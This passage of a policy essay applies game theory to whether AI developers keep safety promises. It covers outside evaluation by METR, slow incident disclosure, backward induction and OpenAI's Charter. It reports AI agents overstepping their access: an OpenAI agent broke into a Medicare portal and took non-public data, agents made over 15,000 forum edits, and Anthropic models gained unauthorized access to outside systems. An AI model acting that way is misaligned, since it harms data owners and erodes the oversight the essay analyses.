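3. A trader whose partner cheats may complain to the judge, at some cost, but only after having paid the fee.
4. The judge awards damages against the cheat, who is free to refuse payment.
5. The judge records any refusal, and later partners who consult the record turn the cheat away.

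The judge has no police, so a cheat pays damages only to keep a clean record. This limits how large the damages can be. Suppose the fee is 0.1 in the running example. Honest trade is then worth 0.9 a year, and all later years together are worth 8.1. Damages must cost the cheat at least 1, or cheating would still be profitable, and at most 8.1, or the cheat would rather give up trading than pay. They must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. The system can work despite a good deal of friction. In one case that Milgrom and colleagues work out, traders with a δ of 0.9 stay honest even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, complaining costs three times the profit on a trade, and half of any damages are lost in the transfer.

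A public register alone would not be enough, because checking a partner and reporting a cheat both cost a trader something and mostly help other people. In this system, victims can claim damages only if they checked their partner, so traders have a selfish reason both to check and to report. The judge could still demand bribes from honest traders by threatening them with a bad record, but Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind.

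They modelled the judge on the medieval law merchant, a body of commercial custom, and on the trade fairs of Champagne. Historians dispute that account. An article published by Naked Capitalism (2015) argues that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public institutions, including a dedicated court. The law professor Emily Kadens calls the story of a medieval law merchant a myth. The mathematics does not depend on the history, but if the critics are right, there is less reason to believe that traders ever relied on reputation and a private judge alone.

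AI developers have no such judge. Researchers have scored companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House (Step 8), but nobody has to consult those scores before dealing with a developer, and the scorers cannot award damages. A judge would also need evidence, and most evidence about a developer's conduct is inside the company.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic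 was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The public could read that conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that something important is missing, but they can't infer a breach from that, because an honest developer also has secrets to protect from its rivals.

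METR's access brought disagreements into the open. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

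A small difference like this can matter if a promise takes effect only at a threshold, because a developer that decides for itself when it has reached the threshold can postpone the obligation without openly breaking it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report could not have raised this doubt with the same authority.

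The terms of access affect how much a published review is worth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. When a developer has a veto, outsiders may never hear of the reviews it blocks, so the published ones can give too favourable a picture.

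Earlier in the year, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic withheld from its public February report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. When METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

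SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that such access amounts to a check, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A developer that wanted to break a promise could therefore shut the evaluators out first, though their departure would itself be a warning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Even an evaluator with full access might be unable to establish that a developer had broken a promise to wait until its safeguards were "ready". A promise not to start pretraining before January would be much easier to check.

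Outsiders may also see what a developer does without seeing why. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that fails its safety tests, and half its models come out late. Outsiders who never see the test results cannot tell whether it is delaying the dangerous models or the ones that are cheapest to delay. Luo and Wolitzky (2024) analyse this kind of problem in *Marginal Reputation*. In one of their examples, a player wants a reputation for fighting only in response to an attack. Potential attackers know how often it has fought, but not whether it had detected an attack each time.

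Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient player can earn the benefits of this reputation if it would prefer to fight when it detects an attack, supposing it had to fight a given number of times. If it would prefer to fight at other times, and others think it unlikely to follow a fixed rule, a record of fighting does almost nothing to deter them. Similarly, outsiders should consider which models a developer would choose to delay if it had to delay some. If the models that fail the tests are also the most capable and profitable, the developer would rather delay the harmless ones, so a long record of delays is poor evidence that it keeps its promise.

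### How long it took to find out

An intrusion in Australia did not involve a broken promise, but it shows how long outsiders can remain unaware of a serious incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

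News reports disagree about the date of the intrusion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister said 18 June, while ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he said 18 July. By the dates in the tabled documents, Australia heard nothing about the intrusion for 83 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 of those days.

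OpenAI was also slow to disclose an incident in which its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over another incident. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and that it was working on a framework. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

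A developer may not know what there is to disclose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and found three. It missed a fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review can therefore uncover problems before the reviewers read anything. A later search that began with 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

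The longest of these delays lasted about fifteen months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 report. The lapse was not necessarily deliberate, but a deliberate breach might have stayed hidden as long.

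Fifteen months is well within the running example's six-year limit, but too long if the gain from breach is nine times the value of trust every year. Delays matter more for short promises. Australia waited 83 days, about twice the length of a six-week pause, so a developer that trained through such a pause could have finished well before anyone heard of it.

How the facts came out matters more than how long it took. Australian security agencies did not detect the intrusion. The government learned of it because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email, which a developer determined to hide a breach would not do. Outsiders also cannot estimate *q* by counting disclosed incidents, because they do not know how many others stayed hidden. But a news agency exposed the forum incident, which is some evidence that developers cannot count on secrecy.

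### Who would punish the developer

The risk of being found out deters a developer only if the people who find out would do something that harms it. Customers mostly want a good model at a low price and protection for their data. A company that uses a model to write software may be angry if the developer secretly trains on its code. It is less likely to leave if the developer ends a promised pause early, since that might bring it a better model sooner. Leaving also costs customers money if they have built their products around the model.

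Investors care about a broken promise when it threatens future profits, for example by provoking lawsuits or driving away staff. They may welcome a breach that gives the developer a lead. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its delay, which suggests that investors do not always dislike restraint, but this doesn't show that they would punish a company for abandoning it.

Employees can see much more than customers or investors, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. Some of them joined because of its safety promises, which is why Amodei thinks recruits can put pressure on the companies they turn down. An employee who objects to a breach may still stay to keep unvested shares or because no other employer seems better. Staff can do a developer the most harm when a breach offends many of them at once and a rival with a better record is hiring.

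Rivals have the most direct interest in a joint pause, but punishing a breach harms them too, as Step 1 explained. A rival that wants to resume training could also use another developer's breach as an excuse. This gives it a motive to exaggerate, so outsiders have reason to doubt its accusations.

Governments can investigate a developer and legislate, as well as withhold trust. ABC News reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive and announced an inquiry that would consider whether the company could face criminal charges. He objected to the intrusion, the delay, and the way OpenAI had given notice. Information Age reported that the affair strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. But officials kept working with OpenAI because they needed its technical briefing to understand what the agent had done. A government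 may likewise hesitate to cut off a developer whose models or expertise it needs.

The deterrent is therefore only the trust that the developer would lose from groups that would learn of the breach and be offended by it. Suppose trust is worth 1 a year, but 0.4 of that comes from customers who would not react. If exposed, the developer then loses 0.6 a year, or 5.4 in today's terms, and the minimum *q* rises from 0.11 to 0.19. If only the staff would react, and their trust is worth 0.2 a year, *q* must be at least 0.56.

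### Whose reputation is at stake?

Most of the people who make a company's decisions will leave before it closes, so they need a reason to protect a reputation that will outlast their time there. The economist David Kreps gives one in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). He imagines a firm that passes through a series of owners, each of whom runs it for a while and then sells it. Buyers pay more for a firm that people trust. In the running example, an owner who keeps the firm's promises gets 1 this year and can sell the firm next year for 10, which is worth 9 today. An owner who breaks them gets 2 this year but has only a worthless name to sell. The sale price gives even an owner who will soon sell a reason to care about the firm's distant future.

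Kreps also explains why a firm might want a recognisable culture. No promise covers every circumstance, so partners need some idea of how the firm will behave in unexpected ones. The firm can give them this by applying a simple principle consistently. It may benefit from following the principle even where it fits badly, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible exception from a breach. For an AI developer, "we do not train during a pause" is a better principle in this respect than "we do not do risky training during a pause".

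If a reputation can be sold, an unreliable owner may buy it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which customers do not notice when a firm's name changes owner. It shows that reliable owners cannot be the only buyers of good names, because unreliable owners also gain from a name that customers trust. Outsiders usually know who runs an AI developer, but control can shift inside the company without any public sign, for example when a safety team loses its say over releases. Promises made before the shift still carry the company's name.

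Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) is about groups whose members' records are only partly visible to outsiders. Outsiders judge each member partly by the group's past conduct. Newcomers can suffer for what their predecessors did long after the predecessors have left, and they have less reason to behave well if they will be distrusted anyway. This applies to employees within a company and to companies within an industry. If several AI developers break their pledges, another developer gains less by keeping its own, because fewer people will believe that it has done so.

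Kreps's argument works only for people who share in the reputation's value after they leave. A manager might receive the whole gain from a breach, perhaps as a bonus for an early release, but benefit from the company's good name only while in office. The calculation is then the same as for partners who forgive a breach (Step 1). In the running example, a manager with one year left in office would gain overall from a breach, but a manager with two would not. But if the breach would stay hidden for three years, the manager with two years left would lose nothing by breaching.

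Owning shares can give a manager a reason to care about the company's long-term reputation, but only if the manager has to hold them long enough. Investors can't react to a breach they haven't heard of, so a manager or founder who sells before it is exposed gets a price that still reflects the company's good reputation. An outsider can compare how long a breach would probably stay hidden with how long the people in charge are likely to remain and when they can sell their shares.

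## Step 3: Find the last period

In Steps 1 and 2, another year of dealings could always follow, so a developer that broke a commitment could lose later dealings. In a year that everyone knows is the last, it has no later dealings to lose. This also weakens earlier promises, because parties who expect a breach in the last year have less reason to keep their word in the year before.

### How a known ending undoes earlier promises

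In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described the problem with a story about a chain of shops. In Rasmusen's version, the chain has a shop in each of 20 markets. In one market after another, a local competitor decides whether to open its own shop. If it does, the chain can fight, which hurts both, or share the market. The chain earns more in any single market by sharing, but it seems to have a good reason to fight the first entrant, since that might deter the other 19.

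To find out whether the threat works, start in the last market.

1. In market 20, the chain has no later competitors to frighten, so it shares. The competitor foresees this and enters.
2. In market 19, both sides know what will happen in market 20. A fight now would frighten nobody, so the chain shares again, and the competitor enters.
3. The same reasoning applies to market 18, market 17 and so on, back to market 1.

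Game theorists call this method backward induction. Selten accepted the logic but thought a sensible chain would still fight the early entrants, so he called the result a paradox.

Suppose that developers A and B agree to hold back in each of the next five years, with the payoffs of the running example, and know that they will never deal with each other afterward. In year five, each gains 1 by breaking its promise and has nothing to lose. In year four, each knows that the other will break its promise next year whatever happens now, so keeping this year's promise brings no later benefit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both break their promises from year one and each gets 0. If both had kept their promises, each would have got about 4.1 in today's terms. A longer agreement would fail in the same way, even if it ran for 500 years.

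The result is more robust for promises than for the chain. The chain's game has another equilibrium, in which the chain threatens to fight everyone and nobody enters, but the chain would not carry out that threat. Rasmusen points out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such alternative. Any plan that keeps a promise in the last year does worse than the same plan with a breach in that year. Since both sides will therefore break their promises in the last year, the same is true of the year before.

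Backward induction requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge (Step 2). *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this makes cooperation possible. Backward induction also requires that no dealings follow the last round. A six-week pause has a last day, but a company that pauses will still want recruits and the trust of regulators in week seven. An outsider should therefore look for the last dealing in which the developer's word matters, which may come long after the promise expires.

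### When nobody knows the date

AI developers do not know when their dealings will end. A merger or a government takeover could end them, and so could an AI system so capable that later agreements no longer matter. Let *h*, the end risk, be the yearly chance that the dealings stop whatever the parties do. (Step 4 deals with a breach that itself ends them.)

Let 0.9 now measure only how much the developer discounts a payoff because it comes a year later. That payoff arrives only if there is a next year, so the discount factor becomes 0.9(1 − *h*). With this factor, the condition from Step 2 is

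0.9(1 − *h*) ≥ *g*/(*g* + *q*), or equivalently *h* ≤ 1 − *g*/[0.9(*g* + *q*)].

| Temptation (*g*) | Highest end risk if every breach comes to light | Highest end risk if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 44% |
| 1 | 44% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 5% |
| 9 | 0% | Breach pays even with no end risk |

The running promise would still be worth keeping if the dealings had a 44% chance of ending each year, even though they would then last only about another year and a quarter on average after the current one. Backward induction has no last year to start from, because in any year the dealings reach, their expected future is as long as it was at the beginning.

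Rasmusen contrasts this with dealings that will end at some unknown date before a known deadline. Suppose everyone is certain that AI will make such agreements pointless by the end of 2030, and perhaps sooner. Then 2030 is the last possible year, and the agreement unravels backward from that year. A developer that is certain the end will come by 2030 has a much weaker reason to keep its promises than one that sees the same high risk every year with no deadline.

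The end risk can also change from year to year. In the running example, a single dangerous year does little harm if the dealings are safe afterwards. The later years are worth 9 today, and a developer will risk losing them for a gain of 1 only if the chance of reaching them is below one in nine, so the promise holds through a one-year end risk of up to 89%. But if everyone expects the risk to rise above 44% and stay there, no promise of this kind will hold from that year on, and the year before it is effectively the last period.

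### What the 2026 forecasts imply

If the arrival of advanced AI would end the dealings, forecasts of when it will arrive can give a rough value for *h*. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

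The Forecasting Research Institute reported far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction.

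These can be converted into a yearly risk, *h*, by assuming that it stays constant. An even chance by 2050, 24 years away, means that (1 − *h*)²⁴ = 0.5, so *h* is about 2.8%. When the AI Futures Project published its update, 2028 was about 14 months away, which gives an *h* of 31% at the low end of the project's range and 59% at the high end.

| Forecast | Yearly end risk | Discount factor | Largest temptation outweighed if every breach comes to light | Largest if half do |
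|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert: 2050 | 2.8% | 0.87 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| AI Futures Project: 35% before 2028 | 31% | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| AI Futures Project: 65% before 2028 | 59% | 0.37 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With a temptation of 1, the running promise holds on the experts' date. At 31% it holds only if at least 61% of breaches become known, and at 59% it fails even if everyone sees every breach. Two outsiders who agree about a developer's honesty, its rivals and its gains from breach could therefore disagree about whether its promise will hold because they expect powerful AI at different times.

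The two groups were forecasting different milestones, months apart, so the gap in the table is not simply a disagreement about one event. But the different wording can hardly explain the whole gap, because beating top experts at virtually everything seems at least as hard as beating good professionals in every office job. A more serious problem is that the dealings could continue after either milestone. A company whose AI outperforms every expert may still need electricity, customers and a government's permission to operate. If so, the true end risk is lower than the table's figures.

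The promise depends on when the developer's leaders expect the last period to come, and on when their rivals think they expect it. Leaders who believe everything will be decided within two years have the weakest reputational reason to keep their word. Some of them may also be the most frightened of unsafe AI, which would reduce what they think they could gain from breaking it.

The AI Futures Project's proviso about a deliberate slowdown also matters, because if several developers keep a promise to pause, they postpone the last period. That makes later dealings worth more and gives each developer more reason to keep the promise. If they expect the pause to fail, they also expect the last period to come sooner, which weakens the incentive. Expectations about whether the pause will hold can therefore be self-fulfilling.

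### A small chance of facing a promise-keeper

People often cooperate in games with a known last round, despite backward induction. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains how self-interested players could do so if one player is slightly unsure what kind of opponent it faces.

Suppose A and B will play a known number of rounds with the payoffs of the running example and no discounting. B thinks there is a 90% chance that A is self-interested and a 10% chance that A is a commitment type, a player that follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. Here the rule is tit for tat.

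1. If A breaks a promise that tit for tat would have kept, B learns that A is self-interested. Backward induction then applies, and both get 0 from the next round on.
2. B can choose to keep its promises until A first breaks one. With *n* rounds left, this brings B *n* if A plays tit for tat. If A is self-interested, B loses 1 at worst. B can therefore expect at least 0.1*n* − 0.9.
3. If enough rounds remain, that is more than B could get by breaking its promise now and ending the cooperation.
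4. A self-interested A knows this. It can collect 1 a round for a long time by imitating tit for tat, so it does so until the end is near.

B gets at most 2 from a breach that ends all cooperation. 0.1*n* − 0.9 reaches 2 when *n* is 29, so as a rough estimate, cooperation should last until about 29 rounds from the end.

Kreps and colleagues' bound is much more cautious, because they have to prove that A will keep up the imitation. If A exposes itself, it gets at most 2 and then nothing. If it keeps imitating, they can prove that it gets at least −1 in this round and 0.1(*n* − 2) − 5 afterwards, which adds up to more than 2 only when *n* is above 82. They warn that their bounds are "not tight". In one case, with a temptation of 0.5 and an opponent that is certain to play tit for tat, the formula allows breaches during the last ten rounds, although a breach should occur only in the final round.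 The true figure for the running example is probably well below 82, but the 29 is an unproven estimate.

Neither number depends on the length of the game. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players could cooperate for more than 900. But both depend heavily on B's initial belief and on the assumption that B does not discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, even an endless series of kept promises is worth only 10, so a 10% chance of receiving it is worth 1.

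| B's belief that A plays tit for tat | Rounds needed by the rough estimate | Rounds needed by Kreps and colleagues' bound | Rounds needed by the rough estimate at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 802 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 29 | 82 | No number is enough |
| 30% | 9 | 29 | 22 |
| 50% | 5 | 18 | 7 |

If a round is a year, a 10% chance is of little use to AI developers, who may not have 29 years of rivalry ahead of them. With seven years to go, the argument supports a promise only if partners already think the developer is at least as likely as not to return good faith for good faith. Partners therefore need much more confidence in the developer's character in a short game than in a long one, where a small doubt can sustain cooperation. Step 7 considers what this implies about whether dispositions are redundant.

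Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can continue until near the end even if B knows that A is self-interested, as long as this is not common knowledge. Suppose A is not sure that B knows. A then imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B profits by acting as if the deception had worked. In the same way, everyone in the AI industry might privately doubt a rival's safety pledge and still treat it as sincere. A leaked memo that confirmed these doubts could then end the cooperation, even if every company already knew the pledge was insincere, because each would now know that the others knew.

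They also consider players who have unusual payoffs instead of following fixed rules. Each side thinks there is a small chance that the other would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than cheat it. In AI, such a player could be a developer that fears an accident more than it wants a lead. This kind of doubt can also sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but only if both sides have it. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because the players must also expect each other to cooperate, and there are other equilibria in which they do not.

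### How long a reputation lasts

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the idea to a long-lived player that deals with a series of short-lived partners. Suppose each partner gains 1 by relying on a promise the developer keeps, loses 1 by relying on one the developer breaks, and gets 0 by staying away. A partner then relies on the developer if it thinks the developer is more likely to keep its promise than break it. The partners initially believe there is a 10% chance that the developer is a type that always keeps its promises.

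If the developer keeps every promise, then each time a partner wrongly expects a breach, the next partner's belief more than doubles by Bayes' rule. It rises above 20%, then 40%, then 80%, after which no partner can think a breach likely. The developer therefore faces at most three years of distrust, whatever its partners initially expect a self-interested developer to do. In general, the number of distrustful years is at most ln μ/ln π, where μ is the initial belief and π is the chance of performance at which partners start to rely on a promise. Here that bound is 3.3.

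If the developer loses 1 in each of those three years and gets 1 in every later year, its total is about 4.6 in today's terms. It could secure at least that much in any equilibrium, because it could always behave like the reliable type. This result is stronger than the folk theorem, which also allows endless mutual distrust. For a patient enough player, a few bad years hardly matter, and the guarantee approaches the payoff of one that everybody knows is reliable.

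The guarantee requires that partners can see whether the developer kept its word, even in years when they did not rely on it. A public pause meets this requirement because rivals can see whether the company stopped training even if they did not believe the announcement. Luo and Wolitzky show that the guarantee can shrink to almost nothing when outsiders see what a developer did but not why, as in the delayed-model example in Step 2.

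A self-interested player also cannot keep a false reputation for reliability forever if others see only noisy evidence of its conduct, as Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004. When partners are nearly sure that a developer is reliable, they blame a bad result on chance, so a self-interested developer can occasionally break a promise with little harm to its reputation. Over many years, though, its results will be worse than a reliable developer's, and partners will work out that it is self-interested.

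This result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine, because a patient player can benefit from its reputation for a long time before it fades, and most of the present value comes from those earlier years. The result gives outsiders a reason to treat a developer's long-standing good name with some caution when the evidence behind it is patchy. The longer partners have excused doubtful incidents as accidents, the more useful it is to count those incidents together.

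### What people do when they know the last round

Kreps and colleagues' explanation has some support from laboratory experiments. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. Subjects may therefore cooperate early partly because they want to seem cooperative.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel looked for the effects of backward induction. They reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one in which pairs of subjects played games of four or eight rounds. The payoffs made cooperation either easy or difficult, and each subject played many games with changing partners.

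The payoffs and the number of rounds both affected how many subjects cooperated at first, which would not have happened if subjects had reasoned backwards from the start. With experience, most subjects settled on cooperating until a chosen round, as long as their partner did too, and defecting from then on. As they played more games, they moved that round earlier. Subjects learned backward induction one step at a time, by discovering that they earned more by defecting just before their partners did.

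This unravelling was slow. When Embrey and colleagues used a model of learning to simulate much longer experience, cooperation could persist for a very long time in favourable games. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran computer simulations in which successful strategies spread. There too, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors eventually wiped out cooperation.

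These results give some hope that AI developers will keep their promises, since they will go through the end of their race only once and cannot learn from earlier endings. But a company can work out by reasoning what a student in an experiment learns by losing money. It also has more to gain from moving first, and its staff can plan for months. The experiments are therefore better evidence that cooperation can last while the end is far off than that it would last through the final year.

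### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Some promises fall due only at the end. OpenAI says in its Charter, first published in April 2018, that it is concerned the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

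Suppose the trigger occurs and dealings will end two years later. The trust OpenAI could still lose by refusing is worth at most 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71 years of trust, and backward induction suggests it would be worth less. Losing that trust would deter a company that thought it could still win only if the company had very little to gain by refusing.

The temptation to break the promise might be small, though. The promise applies only when somebody else is ahead, so OpenAI's own chance of winning would already have fallen. The rival could also offer it a share of the proceeds as part of the agreement to assist. But OpenAI would have most reason to refuse in a close race, which is also when it could most easily deny that the rival was near success. It could also deny that the rival was safety-conscious, since the Charter names nobody else to decide.

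The promise has survived one restructuring of the company. OpenAI's first proposal, in late 2024, did not mention the Charter. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on keeping the document when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in October 2025. One of Delaware's conditions was that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). An attorney in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

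The wording in California is weaker. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) obliges the company to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" that the company will use. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone, so a court might, unusually, rule on a developer's safety promise. However, it might find only that OpenAI had to keep the Charter online. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, welcomes the concession as a renewed commitment in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It adds that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear.

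OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but by then it had also published the newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles that guide the company's work. None includes a promise to stop competing. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. He also says OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change, which leaves room for it to withdraw a commitment.

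In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still stands by the promise, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. On 30 November the company proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, which also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. A company can favour competition now and still intend to stop competing at the end. But a plan to hand over staff, computing power or research to a rival would take time to prepare, and outsiders would learn more from evidence of such a plan than from another statement of support.

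### Promises to share extreme profits

A promise to share the profits from AGI has the same weakness. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would commit to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of world economic output. Signing costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. By the time it had to pay, it might be so rich that it no longer needed anyone's trust, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the commitment to be legally binding.

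From 2019, OpenAI had a clause much like this one. It capped what investors could earn, and everything above the cap was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. By September 2026, the stake was worth close to $200 billion.

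Whether the public lost by this exchange depends on how large the profits become. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received all of the most extreme profits, whereas it now gets about a quarter of them plus whatever the warrant brings. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps or the warrant to calculate the break-even point. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit, which oversees safety, a reason to prefer speed. On the other hand, the nonprofit already owns its shares, so it does not have to rely on future managers to hand over money when they could break the promise with little harm to themselves.

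OpenAI has dropped other arrangements that AGI would have triggered. It once reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, but the restructuring ended that too. For years, its agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause through successive announcements and found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

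These were withdrawals, not breaches, and the Microsoft clause was a commercial term that the two companies could change by agreement. But they suggest that a promise of this kind is most at risk when AGI starts to seem close, before anything falls due. While AGI seems remote, the company gives up almost nothing by making the promise and may attract staff and goodwill. As AGI seems closer, investors care more about who will own the profits, and the company has a growing reason to renegotiate. An outsider who waits for the final year to see whether a developer keeps such a promise may find that it no longer exists. The promise to stop competing is still in place partly because two attorneys general made it a condition of the consent OpenAI needed from them.

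## Step 4: Recalculate for a race whose winner cannot be punished

In Step 3, the dealings ended whatever the developer did. A breach can also end them, by giving the developer a lead so large that nobody can punish it for the breach. Hobbes's Foole defended a breach of this kind, one that wins a kingdom. Hobbes's reply depended on the rebel being unlikely to succeed and on the kingdom being insecure if he did. Similarly, anyone judging an AI developer's promise needs to estimate how likely a breach is to put the developer beyond punishment and how much that position would be worth.

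### The escape condition

Suppose everyone sees the breach. Let *w*, the escape probability, be the chance that the breach still puts the developer beyond punishment from next year on. Let *W*, the prize, be the value of that position when it begins. A developer that breaks its promise gets 1 + *g* this year. Next year it has *W* with probability *w*, and otherwise it gets nothing from then on because its partners refuse to deal with it. Keeping the promise pays when

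δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g* + δ*wW*.

In the running example, with *w* at 0.1, this condition becomes 9 ≥ 1 + 0.09*W*. The developer does better by breaking its promises once *W* exceeds about 89, roughly nine times the 10 it could expect from keeping them forever.

| Escape probability (*w*) | Prize above which breach pays if every breach comes to light | The same if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 889 | 394 |
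| 0.1 | 89 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 13 |

If trust is worth $2 billion a year, as in one of Step 1's examples, a prize of 89 comes to about $178 billion. The OpenAI nonprofit's stake in the company (Step 3) is already worth more than that. Lasting dominance of a single industry, rather than control of the world, could therefore be a large enough prize. It is harder to say whether anyone could hold such a position without needing other people's trust.

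Patience doesn't always help here, as it did in Step 1. Suppose the prize is a permanent income of *y* a year, so that *W* is *y*/(1 − δ). The condition becomes

δ(1 − *wy*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*.

If *wy* is 1 or more, the left side is zero or negative, and no discount factor makes the promise worth keeping. With *w* at 0.1, this happens when the winner's yearly income is at least ten times the yearly value of trust. Patience doesn't help because a more patient developer cares more about a permanent prize as well as its future dealings.

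A developer that fears a rival's breach has even less reason to keep its word. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of escaping punishment first and ending the cooperation, the later years of cooperation are worth about 4.3 instead of 9. The prize needed to make breach worthwhile then falls from 89 to about 36, even if the developer's own chance of escape is still 10%.

### A disaster that would harm the breaker too

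Reckless development might destroy the winner along with everyone else. Let *x* be the amount by which a breach raises the chance of disaster next year, and let *D* be the developer's loss in a disaster, on top of its lost dealings. Keeping the promise now pays when

δ/(1 − δ) + δ*xD* ≥ *g* + δ*wW*.

If a breach adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which the developer would lose 100, the prize has to exceed about 139 for the developer to gain by breaching.

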